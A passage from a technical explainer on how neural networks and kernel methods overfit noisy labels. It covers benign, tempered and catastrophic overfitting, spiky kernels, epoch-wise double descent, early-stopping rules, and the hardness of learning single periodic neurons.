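The harm from noise therefore depends on how the network distributes its n units of learnability across modes. If the first n modes have a learnability of 1 and the rest have 0, Σ L_i² equals n and E₀ is infinite. If most of the learnability is spread thinly over very many modes, the squares are tiny and E₀ is close to 1.

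In the earlier example, 1,000 thermometers had noise variance 1 and the true waves had frequencies 1, 5 and 40, the last one weak. If the thermometers are at random positions instead, the network recovers 98% of even the fastest wave, so the signal it misses adds only a few millionths to the error. But E₀ is 2, so the test error is 2 and the excess error is 1, nearly all of it from noise.

E₀ contains no θ_i, so it depends only on the kernel, the number of examples and the distribution of the inputs. Zhou, Vardi and colleagues (2023) showed in *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* that, under the same Gaussian assumption, the error of the interpolating curve is at most E₀ times the error of the best-tuned ridge fit, whatever the target. No smaller factor would work for every target, because the ratio of the two errors is exactly E₀ when the labels are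 pure noise.

### Tests on images, and task-model alignment

Canatar and colleagues used methods from statistical physics to derive an equivalent formula and tested it on real images. They calculated the kernel's modes and eigenvalues numerically from the dataset and compared the predicted errors with those of trained kernel methods.

One test used the neural tangent kernel of a two-layer network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and, as a separate task, 8s from 9s. The predictions closely matched the measured errors, which fell much faster for 0s and 1s. The kernel had nearly the same eigenvalues in both tasks, so the eigenvalues alone couldn't explain the difference.

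The labels differed in how their power was spread across the kernel's modes. Canatar and colleagues measured this by C(ρ), the share of the target's power in the ρ modes with the largest eigenvalues, and C(ρ) rose faster for 0s and 1s. They call the concentration of power in these modes task-model alignment. They proved that if one of two targets on the same inputs has the higher C(ρ) at every ρ, it also has the lower error, relative to its total power, at every number of examples. Whether spectral bias helps or hurts depends on this alignment, so the eigenvalues alone can't show whether a kernel suits a problem.

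They found the same thing with a Gaussian kernel on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the eigenvalues were again similar but the alignment was very different. When they added noise of variance 0.5 to the labels, the error rose to a peak and then fell as the training set grew, instead of falling steadily. The peak came entirely from the variance component of the error. Adding noisy examples can therefore make an under-regularised fit worse until the training set is large enough to pass the peak.

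The evidence for actual networks is narrower. Canatar and colleagues trained a network with 50,000 hidden units on a linear target with 25 input dimensions, and its error followed the formula until the training set became large enough for the network's finite width to matter. Simon and colleagues found good agreement for ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 500 units, on artificial tasks and on two-class subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10. In one of these tests, the agreement held even at a width of 20. These tasks were all small, so they don't show that the formula describes large networks whose kernels change a lot during training.

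### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* by Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) sorts interpolating methods by how their test error changes as the number of examples grows, with the rest of the problem fixed. Overfitting is benign if the test error approaches σ², the best possible value. It is tempered if the error settles at a finite level above σ², and catastrophic if the error grows without limit. In classification, where the error can't grow without limit, catastrophic means no better than guessing.

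For a kernel method with plenty of data, the missed signal vanishes, and the test error approaches E₀σ². So E₀ decides the matter. Suppose the eigenvalues fall as i^(−α), where i is the mode's place in the order and α is larger than 1. Then L_i = 1/(1 + κ i^α). For large n, an integral over i can replace the sum over modes, and integrating by parts gives

n = ∫ L di = −∫ i (dL/di) di = α ∫ L(1 − L) di = α (n − Σ L_i²).

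The last expression contains the denominator of E₀, so E₀ = n/(n − Σ L_i²) = α.

Under these assumptions, the test error does not depend on the number of examples. A ReLU network on the circular track has α = 2, so full training doubles its test error from σ² to 2σ². If the creases are fixed and only the output weights train, the eigenvalues fall as 1/k⁴ and the error is 4σ². A steeper spectrum means a stronger spectral bias, which delays the fitting of noise but makes the noise more harmful once the network has fitted it.

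Mallinar and colleagues also analyzed the two extreme cases. If the eigenvalues fall faster than any power of i, as they do for a Gaussian kernel, E₀ grows without limit and the overfitting is catastrophic. If they fall faster than 1/i by only a suitable logarithmic factor, the overfitting is benign. For ReLU networks with inputs on a d-dimensional sphere, α is (d + 1)/d, so the excess error is about σ²/d and shrinks as the dimension rises.

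Simulations with Gaussian random features, which satisfy the theory's assumptions by construction, confirmed the value ασ². Real networks also looked tempered. A residual network learned to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 with some of the labels flipped. Its test error grew with the share of flipped labels, and levelled off above zero as the training set grew.

Catastrophic overfitting can take many examples to appear. In a simulation on a 1,000-dimensional sphere, the Gaussian kernel had still not diverged after a million examples, so a finite experiment in many dimensions may misclassify a method.

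### A check with straight lines

In one dimension, the doubling can be checked without any assumption about Gaussian features. With λ_k = 1/k², the smallest-norm curve is the one with the smallest average squared slope, and so it simply joins neighbouring readings with straight lines. At a fraction t of the way from one thermometer to the next, noise contributes an error of (1 − t)ε_j + tε_{j+1}, whose variance is

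σ² ((1 − t)² + t²).

Averaged over t from 0 to 1, noise adds 2σ²/3 to the error. This average doesn't depend on the distance between the thermometers, so it is the same for random positions as for even spacing. Overfitting is tempered, as the formula predicted, but the added error is 2σ²/3 instead of σ².

For even spacing, dividing the patterns among aliases gives exactly the same 2σ²/3. The general formula goes wrong because it treats sine waves as independent random numbers. A straight line between two thermometers depends only on their two readings, so an error elsewhere on the track doesn't affect it, whereas in the formula every error affects every mode.

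Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023) make this criticism in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, noting that theorists have justified the Gaussian assumption only as the input dimension grows to infinity. Mallinar and colleagues also listed the assumption as something to check for each kernel. In their experiments with the Laplace kernel, whose interpolation approaches straight lines in one dimension, the excess error fell roughly as 1/d, but they couldn't tell whether the constant factor was 1 or smaller.

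How much the positions matter depends on how steep the spectrum is. The table compares the noise error on evenly spaced thermometers, calculated from the alias shares, with the value from the formula.

| Eigenvalues | Noise error, even spacing | Noise error, formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1/k² | 0.67σ² | σ² |
| 1/k⁴ | 0.87σ² | 3σ² |
| equal up to mode n, then zero | σ² | unlimited |

On an even grid, the error from noise never exceeds σ², because the waves stay orthogonal at the sample points. The formula is best used as a guide to what kind of overfitting occurs at scattered points and what makes it worse, but its exact constants aren't reliable in low dimensions.

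### What theorists have proved about wide networks

The result for straight lines also holds for trained networks. Lai and colleagues, who proved that early stopping reaches the optimal rate on an interval, also analyzed the same wide network when training continues, using n evenly spaced inputs. After a training time of order n² log n, its output differs from the straight-line interpolation by at most a constant times √(log n)/(n − 1)², everywhere on the interval and with high probability. For 1,000 examples, this bound is a few millionths times the constant. The network therefore has nearly the same error as the straight lines, and its excess error stays above a positive constant that depends only on σ, however many examples there are.

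This appears to contradict the many reports of networks that fit their training data perfectly and still predict well. Lai and colleagues suggest that much of the disagreement comes from classification experiments that stop training once the network gets every training label right, which can be long before the loss reaches zero. They tested this with AlexNet, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The more labels they corrupted, the longer the network took after the best stopping time to get every training label right.

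Joshi and colleagues studied a different idealisation, an infinitely wide ReLU network that fits every reading exactly with the smallest possible weights. No fixed kernel describes this network. Its function has as few straight pieces as possible, so it overshoots the readings where a straight-line interpolation would change direction. If two thermometers stand almost on the same spot and have different errors, the line through their readings is extremely steep, and the overshoot becomes a tall spike.

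When the examples lie at random positions, these spikes make the average squared error grow without limit as examples accumulate, so the overfitting is catastrophic. The average absolute error stays within a constant factor of its best value, so the same network's overfitting is tempered by that measure. On an even grid, where no two thermometers are very close, the overfitting is tempered in squared error too. Which of the three labels applies therefore depends on the choice of loss and where the examples lie, as well as on the network.

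### Hiding the noise in narrow spikes

Haas and colleagues showed that the problem is general for ordinary kernels in a fixed number of dimensions. Their theorem covers a family that includes the Laplace kernel and, with additional work, the tangent kernels of ReLU networks. If a curve's training error is below σ² by a constant fraction, and its norm is at most a constant multiple of that of the smallest-norm interpolating curve, its excess error stays above cσ² for some positive constant c. This includes networks that train too long, even if they never reach zero training error.

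This is because a limited norm also limits how abruptly a curve can leave the truth to fit a wrong reading and then return. In one dimension, each noisy reading makes the curve inaccurate over about 1/n of the track. With n readings, the inaccurate stretches cover a constant fraction of the track.

A curve that overfits harmlessly must therefore contain much sharper features. Haas and colleagues built one by adding a second kernel to an ordinary smooth kernel K. The extra kernel has a small height h at distance zero and falls off so quickly that it is practically zero between any two different thermometers. The combined kernel gives a curve of the form

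f(x) = Σ_j w_j [K(x, x_j) + h S(x, x_j)]

where S is a narrow spike around thermometer j with a peak of 1. At the thermometers, the spike contributes only to its own reading, so the weights w must satisfy (K + hI)w = y, where K now stands for the matrix of kernel values between thermometers and I is the identity matrix. These are exactly the equations of ridge regression with a penalty of ρ = h/n. Away from the thermometers the spikes vanish, and f is the ridge curve. At each thermometer, the spike adds just enough to reach the noisy reading.

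For 1,000 thermometers and the three waves with the weak one at frequency 40, the best ridge penalty has an excess error of 0.032. If we add spikes to that fit so that it passes through every reading, and the spikes occupy 1% of the track and have the full noise variance of 1 there, the excess error rises to only about 0.042. Joining the readings with straight lines gives 0.67.

Haas and colleagues proved that this approach is consistent, meaning that the excess error goes to zero as n grows, if h shrinks slowly enough and the spikes narrow quickly enough. In one dimension, the spikes must be somewhat narrower than 1/n², about the distance between the closest two of n random points. For suitably smooth targets, the spiky curve reaches the optimal rate up to a logarithmic factor, so interpolation itself neither helps nor hurts there.

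They then translated the spikes into a change to the network's activation function. In their experiment, the change was to add a very small, fast wave to ReLU:

ReLU(z) + 0.014 sin(100z + π/4).

The ripples of the hidden units add up at the training points and cancel between those points. Haas and colleagues trained a network with 20,000 hidden units and this activation on 15 noisy points on a circle. It quickly fitted all 15 and had a test error close to the best possible, whereas the same network with plain ReLU overfitted harmfully. When they put the trained weights into a network with plain ReLU, the spikes disappeared and the smooth signal remained.

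The demonstration used fifteen points on a circle and a network wide enough to behave nearly like a fixed kernel. Other amplitudes and frequencies for the wave added to the activation did worse, and Haas and colleagues leave open how to design such activations for more complex networks and datasets.

### Why more high-frequency capacity can reduce the harm

Being able to produce faster waves can help a network cope with noise, because a curve that fits the noisy samples must contain their noise, and faster waves allow that noise to be spread out. If a sampled pattern contains noise of size 1 and a single wave carries all of it, the squared error is 1. If M aliases share it equally, the squared error is M × (1/M)² = 1/M. On the track with 25 thermometers and noise variance 0.25, the fit that used only waves up to frequency 12 had an excess error of 0.25. Joining the readings with straight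 lines puts part of every pattern into faster waves and gives an excess error of 0.18, even though it also blurs the true wave at frequency 10.

Zhou and colleagues analyse a simple spectrum as one of their examples. Suppose there are 1,000 examples and the signal lies in 17 modes with eigenvalue 1. There are also M spare modes with eigenvalue 1/M each, so their eigenvalues always sum to 1. Interpolation uses 1,000 units of learnability in total. About 17 go to the signal, and the other 983 have to be spread over the spare modes.

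| Spare modes M | E₀ | Noise error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 9.6 | 8.6σ² |
| 2,000 | 2.0 | 1.0σ² |
| 10,000 | 1.13 | 0.13σ² |
| 100,000 | 1.03 | 0.03σ² |

In every row, the network still recovers at least 99.9% of each signal mode. When it has barely enough spare modes to fit the labels, it must use nearly all of them at full strength, and the error is very large. When it has 100 times as many modes as examples, each mode absorbs a tiny share of the noise.

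Zhou and colleagues express the condition for benign overfitting in terms of an effective rank, (Σ λ_i)²/Σ λ_i², summed over the modes after the first k. It is roughly the number of similarly sized modes available to absorb noise, and it equals M in this example. E₀ approaches 1 if the effective rank grows faster than n while k grows more slowly than n. A spectrum that falls as 1/i² does not meet this condition, because its effective rank is only about 3k. Its eigenvalues keep falling noticeably after the first k, so the largest of the remaining modes absorb most of the noise.

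The eigenvalues of the spare modes must also have a small sum, because together they act on the signal like a ridge penalty. If that penalty is too strong, the network loses real structure along with the noise. In the extreme case of a kernel with only narrow spikes, the fitted curve drops back to zero between thermometers and gives no information about the temperature there. Canatar and colleagues calculated this implicit penalty for the tangent kernels of ReLU networks and found that it was larger in deeper networks, whose eigenvalues fall more slowly at low degrees.

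A method without a fixed kernel follows the same principle. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) studies classifiers that take a weighted vote of all the training labels, where each label's weight grows without limit close to its example. The exponent β controls how strongly the nearest examples dominate. If β equals the input dimension d, a wrong label affects only a vanishing part of the space around it, and overfitting is benign. If β is larger than d, the prediction behaves like a vote among a fixed number of nearest neighbours, and the error stays roughly proportional to the share of wrong labels.

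Ordinary smooth kernels can have a long tail of small eigenvalues without added spikes if the inputs have enough dimensions. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Learning Curves and Prediction Persistence to Under-Regularization of Spectral Algorithms*, letting the dimension grow with the number of examples. If the target is not too smooth, the error stays at the optimal order as the penalty weakens from its best value until the model interpolates the data exactly. For smoother targets, the error is larger by a power of the dimension over a range of weak penalties before interpolation. The smoothness threshold depends on the relation between the number of examples and the dimension.

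## Whether stopping early is still the best choice

So far, early stopping has had lower error than full training. On the track with 1,000 thermometers, the excess error was 0.026 with early stopping and 0.67 with full training. Benign overfitting and spiky kernels narrow that gap, but full training still does slightly worse. Experiments on deep networks raise the possibility that a fully trained network can match or beat its own performance at every earlier point in training, even when many labels are wrong.

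### When the test error falls twice

Most people stop training once the test error starts to rise. If training continues, the error sometimes peaks and then falls again. This is called epoch-wise double descent, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. Umar and colleagues note that the peak grows with the share of wrong labels, and in *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) the double descent disappeared without label noise.

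Even a fixed kernel can produce the pattern. One example is the 1,000 thermometers whose only errors are the calibration errors of 20 data loggers, each shared by 50 neighbouring thermometers. In this example, the true waves at frequencies 1 and 40 each have a squared coefficient of 1, and the wave at frequency 5 has a squared coefficient of 0.25. With λ_k = 1/k², the excess error develops as follows.

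| Stopping time t | Signal missed | Noise fitted | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 2.5 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 1.32 |
| 150 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 1.57 |
| 1,600 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 1.03 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| no stopping | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The network fits the loggers' slow errors first and the strong wave at frequency 40 only later. Stopping at the first minimum gives an error of 1.32, and training has to continue for about 250 times as long before the error falls below that. But the error is slightly higher at the end of the run than at t = 5,000.

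During the second fall in this example, the network keeps adding faster waves, one of which happens to be real, so it does not become simpler. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis that reaches the same conclusion for linear models, where label noise and different learning speeds can cause double descent. For deep networks trained on noisy labels, *Forget Me Not* (2025) reports that most of the examples memorised late in training have correct labels. It attributes this to the network learning difficult but real patterns at the same time as the errors.

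*Two Speeds of Learning* gives a different explanation. The network's hidden features get worse while test accuracy falls, and the wrong labels dominate the updates to the output layer while accuracy recovers. This does not clearly explain the recovery, so the role of the correctly labelled examples in it remains unsettled.

A network can also get worse on some test examples while its overall test error keeps falling. *Forget Me Not* measures the fraction of test examples that a network classifies correctly at some epoch but gets wrong at the end of training. If that fraction is above zero and overall accuracy never drops, the final network is the best one on average but not on every kind of input.

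### High frequencies that shrink again

With a fixed kernel and zero initial output, slower modes keep catching up with faster ones throughout training, so the share of high frequencies in the fitted function keeps growing. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2020), in *Rethink the Connections among Generalization, Memorization, and the Spectral Bias of DNNs*, found that deep networks don't always behave this way.

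They shuffled 10% of the training labels in three image datasets, then trained residual networks and VGG networks (plain convolutional networks without shortcuts) for 1,000 epochs. At each epoch, they took 500 training images and moved each one a short distance either way along a random direction in pixel space. They recorded the network's outputs at 128 points along this path and computed their Fourier transform, which gives the share of each frequency in the network's local variation without using labels.

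The test error fell quickly at first, while the network had not yet fitted most of the shuffled labels. As the network began to memorise them, the test error rose a little and the high-frequency share rose rapidly. Both peaked at about the same time and then declined. The network still reproduced the shuffled labels during the decline, so it had come to fit them with less rapid variation around the images.

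To see how this could happen, Zhang and colleagues built a small problem with two perpendicular line segments in three-dimensional space. Each segment is one class with 51 training points, and one point has the wrong label. The segments stand in for the data manifold, the thin region of input space where real inputs lie. A ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 units learned to separate the segments. Along the segment with the wrong label, the network kept adding high frequencies to fit that one point. Along a line crossing the segment at a right angle, the function became flatter after the network had memorised the point. Accuracy on the segments dropped slightly, and accuracy away from them kept improving.

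So the claim that a network's function only grows more complex was true along the data but not away from it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the second fall of the test error to the flattening, because many test images lie outside the region the training images cover. The toy problem shows that this mechanism is possible, but the evidence that it causes the second fall in image classifiers is only that the two happen at the same time.

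Where they measured also matters. Moving a photograph in a random direction in pixel space produces a slightly noisy copy and almost never another photograph. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues blended pairs of real images and saw the output vary more and more quickly between classes. The output can flatten around each image while steepening at the boundaries between classes, so the two results don't contradict each other.

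### Cats, dogs and randomly labelled cars

In a double-descent curve the second minimum may be higher or lower than the first. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová asked whether the first minimum exists at all in large networks. Their training set was 7,000 images from CIFAR-10: 2,800 cats, 2,800 dogs, and 1,400 cars that each carried a random label, "cat" or "dog", fixed for the whole run. During training they measured the error on 2,000 new images of cats and dogs, and the memorisation error, which is the share of the training cars whose random label the network doesn't reproduce.

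The models ranged from a convolutional network with fixed random features, in which only the output layer trained, to residual networks with a nominal depth of 28. They had about 1, 10 or 100 trained parameters per image. Most ran for 1,500 epochs with a squared loss, about 30 times each from different starting weights.

The fixed-feature model and the small or shallow networks showed the familiar rise in test error as they memorised the cars. The larger deep networks reached their lowest test error only after they had reproduced every random label, and it hardly changed afterwards.

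One objection is that cars look nothing like cats or dogs, so a network can memorise them without affecting how it classifies the animals. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore gave the random labels to 1,400 cats and dogs instead. The larger deep networks again did best after memorising all of them, although with squared loss some of these architectures ended with errors visibly above their lowest. With cross-entropy loss, random crops and flips, and a decaying learning rate, the test error of five architectures levelled off close to its lowest value. In a residual network, the result also held for shares of random labels up to 80%.

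The runs did not strictly interpolate the data. A network reproduces a label once its output has the right sign, but the training loss was still positive and falling after 1,500 epochs. Lai and colleagues had suggested that classification experiments end too early to show the harm from fitting noise. These runs continued well past the point where the networks reproduced every training label, which weakens that explanation for deep networks but doesn't rule it out.

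Other experiments still favour stopping early. In *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025), the test error of an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels reached an early minimum and then clearly rose. Beyond the minimum, the network no longer gave steady, correct predictions on more than half of the correctly labelled training images. It has about 11 million parameters for 40,000 images, which is large by the standards of the cats-and-dogs experiments. The two set-ups differ in the number of classes, the type of noise and the learning rate, and it isn't clear which of these matters. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová present their result as an empirical hypothesis about image classification, and Yuan and colleagues' network looks like an exception to it.

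### A kernel with a penalty built in

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also looked for a solvable model in which training to the end is the best choice. The inputs are random points on a sphere in d dimensions. Each point's label is 1 or −1, depending on which side of a fixed plane through the centre it lies. A share ε of the training labels are instead random, with 1 and −1 equally likely. The learner is a fixed kernel that depends only on the dot product of two inputs.

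When d is large, two random inputs are nearly perpendicular. Only the behaviour of the kernel near zero then matters for pairs of different examples, and there it is nearly a straight line (plus a constant that drops out). The curved, higher-order part shows up only where an example meets itself. The matrix of kernel values between training examples becomes

K ≈ μ₁² C + μ₂² I

where C contains the scaled dot products, I is the identity matrix, μ₁ is the strength of the linear part and μ₂ the strength of the higher-order part.

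This is the spiky kernel again, with spikes of height μ₂². At new inputs, the fully trained predictor equals ridge regression on the linear part with a penalty of b = μ₂²/μ₁². The open question is whether this built-in penalty is too weak or already strong enough.

The right strength depends on how much of the labels a linear function can predict. Let g be the distance from the plane, scaled to have variance 1. The average of the label times g is

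a = (1 − ε) √(2/π)

because a rule-following label contributes the average size of g, which is √(2/π), and a coin flip contributes zero. The linear part then accounts for a² of the labels' variance of 1. The other 1 − a² acts as noise, and the best penalty is the ratio of noise to signal, (1 − a²)/a². Setting b equal to this ratio gives the threshold

c(ε) = [π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1]^(−1/2).

If μ₁/μ₂ is larger than c(ε), the built-in penalty is too weak, and stopping early partly makes up for this. If μ₁/μ₂ is at most c(ε), the test error keeps falling until the model interpolates the training data, and stopping early would only add shrinkage to a fit that already has enough or too much. The threshold doesn't depend on the number of examples or the size of the initial weights.

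For ε = 0.1, a² is 0.516, the best penalty is 0.939 and the threshold is 1.03. For ε = 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.44, so more kernels need early stopping as the noise increases. At any noise level below 100%, though, some kernels don't need it.

The table applies the formulas to Gaussian kernels, exp(−η(1 − x·x′/d)), for ε = 0.1 and 1.5 examples per input dimension. A larger η makes the kernel narrower. The error is the share of new inputs on the wrong side of the plane.

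| Kernel | μ₁/μ₂ | Error after full training | Does stopping early help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nearly linear (η close to 0) | very large | 29.9% | yes |
| η = 0.5 | 1.83 | 25.3% | yes |
| η = 1.2 | 1.03 | 24.6% | no |
| η = 2 | 0.68 | 24.9% | no |

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová proved that the kernel at the threshold has an error at the end of training at least as low as that of any kernel in the family at any time. For η = 0.5, stopping at the ideal moment can therefore gain at most 0.7 percentage points. Only nearly linear kernels can gain several points. In their example, a kernel with μ₁/μ₂ = 0.73, stopping early has no benefit until 26% of the labels are random, and the benefits they mark above that level are between 0.1 and 0.4 points.

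The last row of the table shows that a kernel may get no benefit from early stopping because its penalty is too strong, so a flat or falling test curve doesn't mean that a model is good. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found the same thing in tests with Gaussian kernels on the cats, dogs and cars. Some kernels had test error that rose little or not at all late in training, yet their final errors were quite different.

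The model lacks the useful kind of spectral bias because its rule points in a random direction, unrelated to the directions in which the inputs vary most. Real labels mostly lie in the modes that a network learns first. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová extended the threshold to inputs that vary more in some directions than in others, but they say that a rule aligned with particular directions could change the threshold.

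They also do not explain how a deep network would come to resemble the kernel at the threshold. Their kernel is fixed, while the networks' kernels change. The experiments do not show that the trained networks have a built-in penalty of the right strength.

### Two-layer networks that unlearn

A theory in which the network does learn its own features reaches the opposite verdict. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, analysed a network with m hidden units,

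f(x) = (1/m) Σ_i a_i σ(w_i · x),

where σ is the activation function and the inputs have d random coordinates. The labels depend on a single hidden direction in the input space, plus noise. Montanari and Urbani let n, d and then m become large while the ratio n/(md) stays fixed, so that data and parameters grow together.

If the output weights a_i start small, training has three stages:

- For times of order 1, the hidden units turn towards the hidden direction. Training and test error fall together, and in the simplest case the test error reaches the lowest possible value.
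- Until times of order m, the training error falls slowly and the test error stays roughly constant.
- From then on, the network fits the noise. The training error goes to zero and the test error rises to the level of a kernel method that never learned the direction.

Montanari and Urbani call the last stage "feature unlearning", because the hidden units turn away from the direction they had found.

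Overfitting starts late because a network with small output weights cannot fit random errors. A classical bound implies that the average output weight must first grow to the order of √m, where m is the number of hidden units, and gradient descent takes a time of order m to enlarge the weights that much. At a fixed ratio of examples to parameters, a network with 10,000 hidden units therefore needs weights about 10 times as large as one with 100, and takes about 100 times as long to overfit. If the output weights start at the order of √m, the network mostly skips the useful first stage and generalises poorly.

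The best time to stop is the end of the first stage. In a wide network, the second stage is long, and stopping at almost any point in it before overfitting begins gives nearly the same error.

Most of the analysis uses methods from statistical physics and replaces the network's errors with Gaussian random functions that have the same mean and covariance. Simulations of real two-layer networks agreed well with the analysis. Montanari and Urbani proved a weaker result without the approximation. For bounded activations, the gap between training and test error stays small up to times of order m^(1/4), whereas in the approximate theory overfitting begins at times near m.

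The theory and the cats-and-dogs experiments agree on shallow networks, since the two-layer convolutional network in those experiments also got worse late in training. They disagree on deep networks. A slow onset of overfitting alone can't explain the deep networks' results, because those networks had already reproduced every random label. Umar and colleagues found that moderate noise mainly damages the last layer of large networks, which suggests that the deep networks may have had enough layers to store the labels without losing the features they had learned. No theory yet derives this explanation from the training dynamics.

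### Choosing the moment with held-out data

All of these comparisons use the true test error, which is unknown during training. The standard substitute is the error on a validation set, a group of examples held out from training. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) warns against using the test set to choose the epoch. An epoch chosen that way is the one that happened to suit those particular examples, so its error on them no longer estimates the error on new ones.

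Validation error fluctuates, so the stopping rule needs some tolerance. A common choice is patience, which means stopping only after a set number of epochs without improvement. *Neural networks for nonlinear regression with serially correlated disturbances* (2026) describes a tolerance equal to a fraction of the validation loss after 50 steps, so that changing the units of the data doesn't change the stopping time.

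Double descent also causes trouble for patience. In the logger example, even on perfectly accurate held-out readings, the error would rise after t = 2.5 and stay above its first minimum until about t = 620, long after any ordinary patience had run out. Held-out readings from the same loggers would mislead in the other direction, since they contain the same errors.

Random errors in the validation labels do less damage, since they make epochs harder to compare without favouring the wrong one. If 40% of the labels in a ten-class problem are wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the other nine classes, a network with true accuracy A has a measured accuracy of about 0.04 + 0.56A. A real improvement of 1 point therefore raises the measured accuracy by about 0.56 points. With 2,500 validation images, each measurement has a standard error of about 1 point. Part of that error cancels when two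 epochs are compared on the same images, but small differences remain hard to see.

Holding out more validation data makes it easier to pick the best epoch, but it leaves less data for training, so the networks are worse. On CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, Yuan and colleagues measured a test accuracy of 80.3% when they held out 5% of the training data and 77.4% when they held out 30%. A difference of this size is larger than the benefit of stopping early for many of the kernels above. When a network hardly gets worse late in training, holding out data to find the best epoch can lower accuracy more than stopping there raises it.

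A popular remedy is to find the best number of epochs with a validation set, then retrain on all the data for that many epochs. Zhang and colleagues object that the best epoch may change with the data and that training twice is slow. For a fixed kernel under the 1/k² law, the shift is small. In the worst-case theory, the best stopping time grows as n^(2/3), so going from 80% to 100% of the data requires about 16% more steps, while training for the same number of epochs gives 25% more. There is no such formula for a network whose kernel changes.

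### Choosing it without held-out data

The stopping rules of Raskutti and colleagues and of Yang and Li need the eigenvalues of a fixed kernel, but Yuan and colleagues' method, Label Wave, works on any classifier. After each epoch, it counts the training examples whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch, and averages this count over the last few epochs. The count falls while the network learns patterns that many examples share. When the network starts to fit wrong labels, its predictions on other examples begin to flip back and forth, and the count rises. Label Wave stops training at the first minimum of the averaged count.

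Across image and text datasets, several architectures and noise levels from 10% to 80%, the chosen network was within 1 percentage point of the best one in the run. The method needs no validation set, so it also trains on all the data. With 40% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, it reached 81.6% accuracy, compared with 80.3% for the best validation split.

The method has the same weakness as patience, since it assumes the first turning point is the right one. Yuan and colleagues say it doesn't apply when there is little or no label noise, or when strong regularisation keeps the network from going through the unstable phase. The count may then have no useful minimum. They add that early stopping may be unnecessary in those cases, but a user who doesn't know how noisy the labels are can't tell in advance whether one applies.

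If noise enters with the high frequencies, the network's frequency content would be a natural signal for when to stop. Zhang and colleagues measured it on training images alone, over a range of networks, datasets and noise levels. The epoch at which the high-frequency share peaked had a correlation of 0.88 with the epoch at which the test error peaked, but it had no clear relation to the epoch with the lowest test error. The spectrum therefore can't be used to decide when to stop, though someone who has already trained too long can use it to predict when the test error will start to fall again.

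Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, propose filtering the updates rather than changing when training stops. Each step of training averages the gradients of a small batch of b examples. Their rule changes a parameter only if the square of its average gradient is larger than the variance between examples divided by b − 1. With 128 examples, the average has to be more than about 9% of the standard deviation. The rule keeps updates that most of the batch supports and usually blocks those that only fit a single wrong label. Like early stopping, it relies on errors that examples don't share, so the shared error in a batch of readings from one faulty logger would easily pass.

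## High-frequency targets and the limits on learning them

Stopping rules and filtered updates help when a network learns the useful structure before the noise. If the useful structure oscillates quickly, the network may learn it late or never. This can happen because training is too short, because there are too few examples, or because no known algorithm can extract the structure in a reasonable time, even though the examples contain enough information.

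On the circular track, the lack of an algorithm is never the problem, because anyone can compute all 1,000 coefficients from 1,000 thermometers almost instantly without a network. With many input dimensions, each of the three reasons can apply without the others.

### One wave in many dimensions

The standard test case is the single periodic neuron. Each input x is a list of d independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and the target is

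f(x) = cos(2πγ⟨w, x⟩)

where w is a hidden direction of length 1, ⟨w, x⟩ is the position of x along that direction, and γ is the number of cycles per unit of length. The learner knows everything except w. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can represent the function closely if its width grows as a fixed power of γ, so lack of capacity is not the obstacle.

The correlation between the true wave and one with the same frequency along a slightly different direction v is about exp(−2π²γ²|w − v|²). With d = 100 and γ = 20, a 2-degree error in v makes the correlation less than 0.0001, so this nearly correct direction fits the labels barely better than a completely wrong one.

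This makes gradient descent fail. If the learner is itself a periodic neuron with an adjustable direction, its loss is almost perfectly flat except where that direction is within a degree or two of w. A random starting direction in 100 dimensions is almost certainly close to 90 degrees from w, so more training steps don't help.

A 100-dimensional space has more than 10^100 directions that are at least 2 degrees apart, and high-frequency waves along these directions are nearly uncorrelated with one another. A fixed kernel's learnabilities add up to at most the number of examples, so the kernel would need an impractically large number of examples to recover a typical one of these waves.

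The only hard part is finding the direction w. *Quantum advantage for learning shallow neural networks with natural data distributions* (2025) describes a two-stage method. A quantum algorithm first finds w approximately, then ordinary gradient descent learns the shape of the periodic function, which is easy in one dimension. The quantum stage needs a special kind of access to the data that a stored list of examples doesn't provide.

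### Why no efficient method is likely to find the direction

Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, first asked how many examples a learner with unlimited computing time would need if an adversary could change each label by up to β. Their method covers the sphere of possible directions with a fine grid, counts the examples whose labels are consistent with a wave in each grid direction, and picks the direction with the highest count.

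If β is below a small constant, this works with a number of examples proportional to d log(γ/β). For d = 100, γ = 20 and β = 0.0001, this version of the method uses about 54,000 examples. But the grid has about 10^365 directions, which is too many to ever go through.

Their main result is that a much faster method probably doesn't exist. The result relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The task is to find a step from one point of a given lattice to another that is close to the shortest possible. Cryptographers believe that in the worst case this takes any computer, including a quantum computer, a time that grows faster than any fixed power of d, and they build encryption schemes on that belief.

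A problem that resembles reading a clock links waves to lattices. Each input x comes with the position of a clock hand, γ⟨w, x⟩ plus a small random error, with whole turns discarded. The task is to distinguish such data from data in which the hand points in a random direction. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang had earlier proved that when γ is at least 2√d, an efficient solution would give an efficient quantum algorithm for the lattice problem.

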